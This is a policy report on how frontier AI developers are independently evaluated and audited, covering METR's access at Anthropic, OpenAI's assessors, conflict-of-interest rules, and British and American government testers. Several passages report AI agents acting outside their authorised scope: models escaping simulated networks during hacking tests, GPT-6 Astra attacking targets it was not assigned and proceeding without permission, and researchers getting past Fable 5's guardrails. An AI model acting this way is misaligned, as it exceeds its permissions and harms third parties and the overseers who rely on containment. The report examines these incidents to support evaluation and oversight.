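METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous. Its six staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

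Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. It also requires the evaluators to work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work.

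Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank examiner answers to a public authority and the bank can't dismiss them, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation. In describing METR's terms, Reuters also mentions no channel for showing redacted evidence to a regulator, who could check what the public can't.

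### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

OpenAI's assessors get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, but each gets only what OpenAI and the assessor agreed its task needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest here too.)

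The rules on talking to employees are the most restrictive part. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging system employees use (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

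Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A reasonable argument for this rule is that an employee can be wrong about what another team did. But an employee who wants to report something embarrassing would have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

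OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. It adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That is probably the most important omission, because the July attack on Hugging Face was partly a failure of practice.

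METR uses its own funds for its evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the importance and urgency of the work, but CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources".

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first long assessment of Anthropic on November 5. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the assessment work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The assessment is nevertheless the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside a developer.

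METR worked on the evaluation from August 12 to October 29, using data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

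Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. As with the unpatched flaws in April, outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety. But this time METR has seen the withheld evidence and can say how much its conclusions depend on it.

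A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows more clearly what inside access can add. It compares the report Anthropic published in August with a private version. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

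*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but readers who had only the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was about it.

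The headline finding may have been welcome to Anthropic. The company was about to list its shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the risk report is better evidence of independence, because Anthropic would presumably dislike it.

### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organizations, has tried to define when such work counts as independent. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and others concern disclosing conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used the standard.

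AEF-1 can expose bad evaluation conditions but does not prevent them. It says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, a fifth of the recommended minimum, and reduced the scope of its work.

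On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions, and the arrangements that followed meet some better than others.

To keep an evaluator independent, frontier developers should not own or govern it, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. Developers could still pay it a flat fee. Accenture probably would not qualify as independent, because another part of Anthropic works with it to promote Claude to businesses.

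Developers should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with one another or with the developer's employees. OpenAI's arrangement, with four assessors, is closer to this than Anthropic's programme, in which only METR has the highest level of access.

Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to a company's board and other privileged oversight bodies. Redactions should follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's heavy redactions could arguably satisfy this wording because its training methods are intellectual property, which suggests that the wording is too loose.

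Companies should not sue or otherwise punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. The clause against retaliation does not require a developer to invite a critic back. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after a harsh report, and the donations METR receives help with this.

Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations. The only exception should be sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to this standard but also withholds architecture and legal advice. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is hard to reconcile with it.

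The letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to wider oversight, not a replacement for it. The Forum has its own stake, since its members sell or supply the service the letter recommends, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, works for Transluce.

### Gaps in the conflict rules

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 would let through conflicts that medical journals routinely catch. He begins with the checklist's question about employment, which is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". People who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or are waiting for a job offer can all answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

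Bak-Coleman's most serious example comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR's checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, which was accurate. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR does not appear to have hidden them. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please a prospective employer. Readers of a joint report with redacted evidence can't tell which judgements that person influenced, so they can't discount them. Taking the evaluator off the project would have been safer.

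Two other examples concern past work for OpenAI. One researcher consulted for the company on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. Bak-Coleman writes that the report's checklist doesn't show this researcher's recent employment at OpenAI. These ties are weaker than a pending job, and a former employee may know where to look for problems. Still, evaluators could very easily answer a question about their ties over the past few years.

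Bak-Coleman's next objection is about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator would have to disclose a rival's equity stake. Under the stricter rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a guideline panel member with ties to a competing product's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

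Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in April 2025 and OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements establish the investment and the agreement, but not that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It's also unclear whether a bias would hurt or help OpenAI. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, but OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which could have made it kinder. Goodfire turned the idea down, according to the report that thezvi cites.

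Goodfire's task probably creates a bigger conflict of interest than its shareholders do. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs and improve alignment, and OpenAI states that its own staff are the primary audience. This work is useful, but if Goodfire later reports on those models, it will partly be judging the results of its own advice.

Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has no specific question that would reveal, for example, shares an evaluator had given to a sibling. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover such a case, but the evaluator decides what is relevant, which is a weak safeguard if people don't notice what influences them. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about donors, who can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies while funding the organizations that evaluate those companies.

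His remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't address developers' use of future access to influence current evaluations. METR has conceded the basic point, saying in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its access to products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Evaluators can do little without access, so this pressure affects even those that take no fee.

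METR's record offers some reassurance that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey behind the argument for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic still gave METR more access in August and again in October. Other developers might be less tolerant of criticism, however, and outsiders never see the criticisms that an evaluator decides to soften.

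### METR's money and its ties

David Sacks's charge that METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff is partly about money and partly about people. METR has a fairly strong answer on money. The Associated Press reports in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In August METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024. A developer would find it hard to threaten METR's budget when METR has that much money from elsewhere.

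Developers give METR free model access and tokens, and METR says on its website that it uses them for "evaluations, research, and engineering", so the benefit extends beyond the assessments themselves. A policy of taking no money from AI companies also doesn't rule out donors who have invested in them. This is the part of Sacks's charge that METR doesn't answer in its account of its funding, and a list of large donors with their holdings in AI companies would largely settle it.

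The claim about people is partly true, and METR's own disclosures support it. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That removes the simplest version of the conflict, but it leaves open whether either of them expected the appointment.

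METR says its new conflict of interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias". Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is likely true in a field with only a few dozen organizations. The shortage of experts justifies using some people with ties, but it doesn't justify putting them in charge of assessing their friends' employers. METR could have an outsider without such ties review the evidence before publication.

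### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

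Both accounts could be true. An employee who shows an evaluator a document without permission may break a confidentiality rule and also reveal something the public ought to know. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Balesni said that in the week he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised far more. OpenAI's published November terms fit that description, though they aren't evidence of the reason for the dismissals. All three researchers, who according to thezvi had been closely involved with METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, said the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against their former employer, but readers can check this claim against the terms.

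Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who saw them may now be more careful. An approved list of contacts works only if the people on it feel safe volunteering bad news. The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

### Commercial test contractors

Some outside testers are ordinary businesses, such as Pattern Labs, a security company that OpenAI listed among its testers in 2025 and that now operates as Irregular. A contractor of this kind builds simulated targets, runs a model against them and reports how well the model attacks, but it doesn't inspect the developer's practices.

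Such a test can cause harm. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. OpenAI attributed these incidents to a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing capabilities. Some hacking tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards, as OpenAI's own did in July. Containment then matters more, and the contractor may have built it.

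When something goes wrong, a contractor may be liable for damage to a third party. It also wants the developer to hire it again, and its reputation depends on containing dangerous software. It may lose the client if it blames its own configuration, whereas blaming the model draws attention away from that configuration and supports the developer's claim to have built something powerful. The developer may prefer either explanation, depending on its audience.

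An incident report from either company is better evidence that a model escaped than of why it escaped. An outsider would need the network logs, the test instructions and the model's transcript to work out which safeguard failed. Contracts could require both companies to preserve those records and give them to the victim and a public body, so that neither company controls the only account.

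## Government testing of frontier models

A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for fees or future contracts, so it avoids one of the main pressures that commercial contractors face. But neither Britain's AISI nor the United States' CAISI can make a developer hand over a model, so both still need the goodwill of the companies they test.

### What the two institutes can do

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Parliament has given it no statutory powers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign a voluntary agreement with each, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

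Voluntary access can be extensive. In May 2025 AISI began looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. By the end AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, though it had helped to shape them.

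The institutes differ most in money and openness. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), CAISI's whole budget would cover 25 people and no computing. The government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

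AISI publishes results for named models. Besides the simulated networks, its hacking tests include 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, less than three percentage points above Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Neither company could have credibly made this comparison itself, because each had a stake in the result.

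CAISI also used to publish reports on leading models, but in June the administration reportedly told it to stop (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still develops tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI built with Scale AI, a data company. Scale released the results, and its head of policy said the questions must stay private because models do better on tests they have already seen. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, but it doesn't justify withholding the scores.

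| Body | Basis | How it gets a model | What it publishes | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Part of a British government department | Agreements with developers | Results for named models | None |
| CAISI | Part of NIST | Agreements with developers | No reports on leading models since mid-2026 | None |
| National Security Agency | June 2026 executive order | Developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Classified assessments, shared with some developers and researchers | None under the order |
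| Commerce Department | Export controls | Doesn't need one | No test results in the one case so far | Can bar foreign users, which took two models offline in June |

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the design before it attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

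CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and produced a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. It told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The product was already on sale, so OpenAI's own testing had missed something that a small public team could find. A tester with a fixed budget and a short deadline might well have stopped when the flaws looked harmless. But the detailed account comes from OpenAI, which published it in September 2025, after the fix, as an example of successful cooperation. One success doesn't show how many other problems CAISI reported, or whether OpenAI fixed them all as quickly.

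### GPT-6 Astra outside its task

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, in a simulation where no real system was at risk. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%.

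OpenAI had described Astra as better behaved than Sol. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI states that Astra is stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim about browsing and office work.

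Both results could be correct. A model may behave well on ordinary coding tasks and badly when its task is hacking and its safeguards are off. The British figure also covers only completed attacks, so it depends on both willingness and skill. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol and would complete more attacks even if the two models tried equally often, so skill may explain some of the nearly fivefold difference. This hardly matters to a potential victim, but a legislator choosing between rules on what models can do and rules on how they behave would want willingness and skill measured separately.

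Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described the independent findings in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. In some tests, Astra asked for permission and then continued without getting it. Socket sells software security, so it has a reason to publicise such results, but the omission is easy to check. OpenAI deserves credit for the system card disclosure. A government tester can also publish its own account, which makes it harder for the developer to confine an awkward result to a document that few people read.

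AISI's report came more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The institute would have had no power to delay the launch even if the result had been much worse.

### When the institute's own tests went wrong

AISI has also had trouble containing the agents it tests. OpenAI's August disclosure about incidents at outside testers includes an AISI evaluation in which agents had to take over three connected simulated networks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. OpenAI reports 19 events in which agents acted outside the simulation. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from another developer.

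The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but a list of forbidden systems can't cover the whole internet. AISI intended the simulation to be the boundary and relied on the agents to understand that.

Afterwards the institute worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what an agent had left there and notify affected users. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI is tightening internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model's restraint. In making the last change, AISI concedes that its set-up was part of the problem. That counts in its favour, because a public tester also has a reason to blame the model. Although it has no sales to lose, developers may be less willing to lend models to an institute that can't contain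 them.

### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, the day OpenAI released its plan for federal law, President Trump signed an order that gave the leading role in evaluation to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects sensitive American ones. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs several departments to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

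The director must consult White House officials and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, through NIST, only advises on the scheme's design, and the order never mentions CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests the assessments may build on CAISI's existing work.

Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The order states that these provisions don't authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), however, calls the scheme only "voluntary in form" and describes the classified benchmarks and government-managed review period as significant new mechanisms.

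The benchmark measures only hacking ability. It wouldn't measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and it might not detect the problem AISI found in Astra, which concerned what the model did without being asked.

On August 3 the White House said it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But under the order the government designs the framework "with AI developers", so the companies being tested may know more about it than the public does.

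OpenAI wanted CAISI to do the evaluations. Lehane told Politico that CAISI had the necessary "sophisticated testing" and that OpenAI and Anthropic already worked closely with it. He also worried that companies wouldn't know when a model had crossed the NSA's threshold. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports these objections, but it also reports that Sam Altman praised the order for getting "the balance right".

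Lehane's reasons are sensible, and a civilian body can more easily publish its methods and test for other dangers. His reasons are also convenient for OpenAI, because CAISI is small, OpenAI knows CAISI's staff and procedures, and CAISI could not block a release under OpenAI's plan. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, which is slight evidence that it doesn't simply want a weak tester.

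### A tester that uses the product

The NSA reportedly also uses the models it would judge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos, even as the Defense Department argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios couldn't establish how the NSA was using the model, but most other organizations with access were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

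*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on the same two unnamed sources, so the offensive use is plausible but not established.

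If the report is right, the NSA may be very good at measuring what Mythos can do. Its operators would quickly notice if the model were worse than advertised, and the agency has little reason to deceive itself about its own tools. The conflict of interest mostly affects how the agency uses the results. Because it attacks foreign networks, it benefits when powerful models stay scarce and its targets have fewer ways to find and fix their flaws. That could make it too ready to restrict a model, although its need for prosperous, cooperative suppliers could also make it too lenient. The public can't see the scores, so it can't correct for either bias.

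Early access adds to the problem because a model that finds unknown flaws is most useful to an attacker before anyone has patched them. The 30-day period could put the NSA ahead of the defenders among the trusted partners. The order makes access subject to appropriate "use" requirements, which could limit the agency to testing, but it doesn't itself forbid operational use or require the NSA to keep its testers apart from its hackers. The order also gives the NSA an advisory role in setting up a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates patches. The agency faced similar temptations when it helped set encryption standards.

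None of this is unique to Anthropic. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that are a step towards using their models on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The essay proposes a partial remedy for a related programme, in which private companies would carry out cyber operations for the government. Whenever officials decided whether an AI system was fit for use, they would have to tell several congressional committees and explain the decision. The same duty would suit the NSA's evaluations, because committee members could check secret evidence that the public can't see. CAISI would have a weaker conflict, because its parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American business.

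### Why Fable 5 went offline

The government stopped a release in June without using either institute. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails, on June 9. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and heard no objection.

Two days later Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had got past the guardrails, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the government told the company on June 12 to take Fable and Mythos down within 90 minutes but gave no details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone.

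Good evidence indicates that Amazon was the source. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that CNN had learned the government's unnamed "trusted partner" was Amazon. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal also traced the bypass to Amazon's researchers. Amazon did not confirm this, and a spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

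Amazon's report may not have been the only cause, because at least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called officials. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that those companies had been testing the release and had also found a workaround.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it was acting against part of its own financial interest. That makes the report more credible than the same warning from a rival. But Amazon also has customers to protect and a relationship with the government to maintain, and the other callers may have had different motives.

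Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple, that other public models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, agreed that the government had overreacted. She said that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had chosen her as an outside reader and given her the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

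CAISI or AISI could have helped settle this dispute by putting the same requests to Fable and several rival models and comparing the answers. If the rivals did equally well, restricting Fable alone would have achieved little. The government published no such comparison.

In June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a product to keep on sale and was playing down the danger. The two positions are compatible, since Fable had guardrails that Mythos Preview lacked, but each suited the company's interests at the time.

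On June 26 the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models.

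Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Ten days before the restriction, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any authority for the government to approve models. The government used export controls instead, though they are poorly suited to the danger because they don't prohibit an American criminal from using the model. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies now have a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary tests, but they can't know in advance what evidence would lead to a ban.

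While GPT-5.6 was delayed the same month, only vetted partners had access. According to Reuters, Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Three weeks earlier, he had praised an order that invited the government to help choose early users.

### Who directed the testers by December

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a larger budget would do little for public confidence if the centre still published no results on leading models.

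Responsibility for AI policy was also shifting towards the intelligence agencies. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that this arrangement treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

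The government was relying on the companies to arrange their own checks. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from early December, signatories of the White House accord had promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They wanted the independent board overseeing those teams to meet by January 31, 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, had already asked what role government testing would play if companies hired their own evaluators. The administration had not said how it would monitor the accord, and no federal law determined whose finding would prevail if CAISI and a company's auditor disagreed.

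## Laws that require independent audits

An audit checks whether a company meets stated requirements, while an evaluation like AISI's tests what a model can do. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In September, California enacted two laws about who may audit AI systems, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. Later that month, six companies promised in the White House accord to hire auditors.

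One way to compare these texts is by whether a developer could comply with each while choosing a friendly auditor and limiting what that auditor sees.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody | The six signatories, by their own promise |
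| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | No rule | No rule, though the state decides which organizations to designate | No rule |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The client may pay "reasonable compensation" | The client may pay market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result | No rule |
| Ties that disqualify | A financial interest of either party in the other | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, seeking a job with the client during the audit, recent employment there in a relevant role | Operational or management dependence on the client | None listed |
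| What the auditor may see | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | No right of access | No right of access | No rule |
| What the public learns | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | The state's criteria for auditors, but no audit results | Nothing required |
| Penalty | Up to $3 million per violation | The auditor can lose its registration | The auditor can lose its designation | None |

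### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. From January 2028, a developer above both thresholds must hire an outside party each year to check its compliance with the section of the act that covers its safety framework, risk reports and public statements about risk. The audit doesn't cover the separate duty to report safety incidents.

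The developer picks the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, so the auditor can't own shares in the developer and the developer can't have invested in the auditor. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", and the audit provisions have no rule about people who recently worked for the developer or hope to work there. The audit report must name the staff involved and list their conflicts of interest, so readers should learn about some of these ties. An auditor with a disclosed conflict can still sign the report.

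The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they make it harder to write a detailed critical report. The developer will probably also be the first to decide which materials are necessary. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview employees or run the models, so METR's voluntary terms at Anthropic are in some ways more generous than what Illinois guarantees.

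Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must justify its redactions as fully as it can without revealing the redacted information. Officials can request the report, but their copy is also subject to redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to receive some.

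Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate penalty for subsequent violations. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.015% for one with $20 billion in revenue. For the largest developers, the publicity from a bad audit report would probably do more harm than a fine, and the audit provisions would not stop them from releasing a model after such a report.

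A developer in Illinois could choose a lenient audit firm, provided neither had a stake in the other. The developer could make the auditor's work difficult, but it couldn't lawfully withhold a document the auditor needed.

The most useful provision for judging developers' claims is probably a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban is in the section that the auditor checks, so the auditor could compare a developer's public statements with its internal records, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. As written, the ban covers exaggerated danger as well as exaggerated safety. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious auditor might accept almost any best guess on those grounds.

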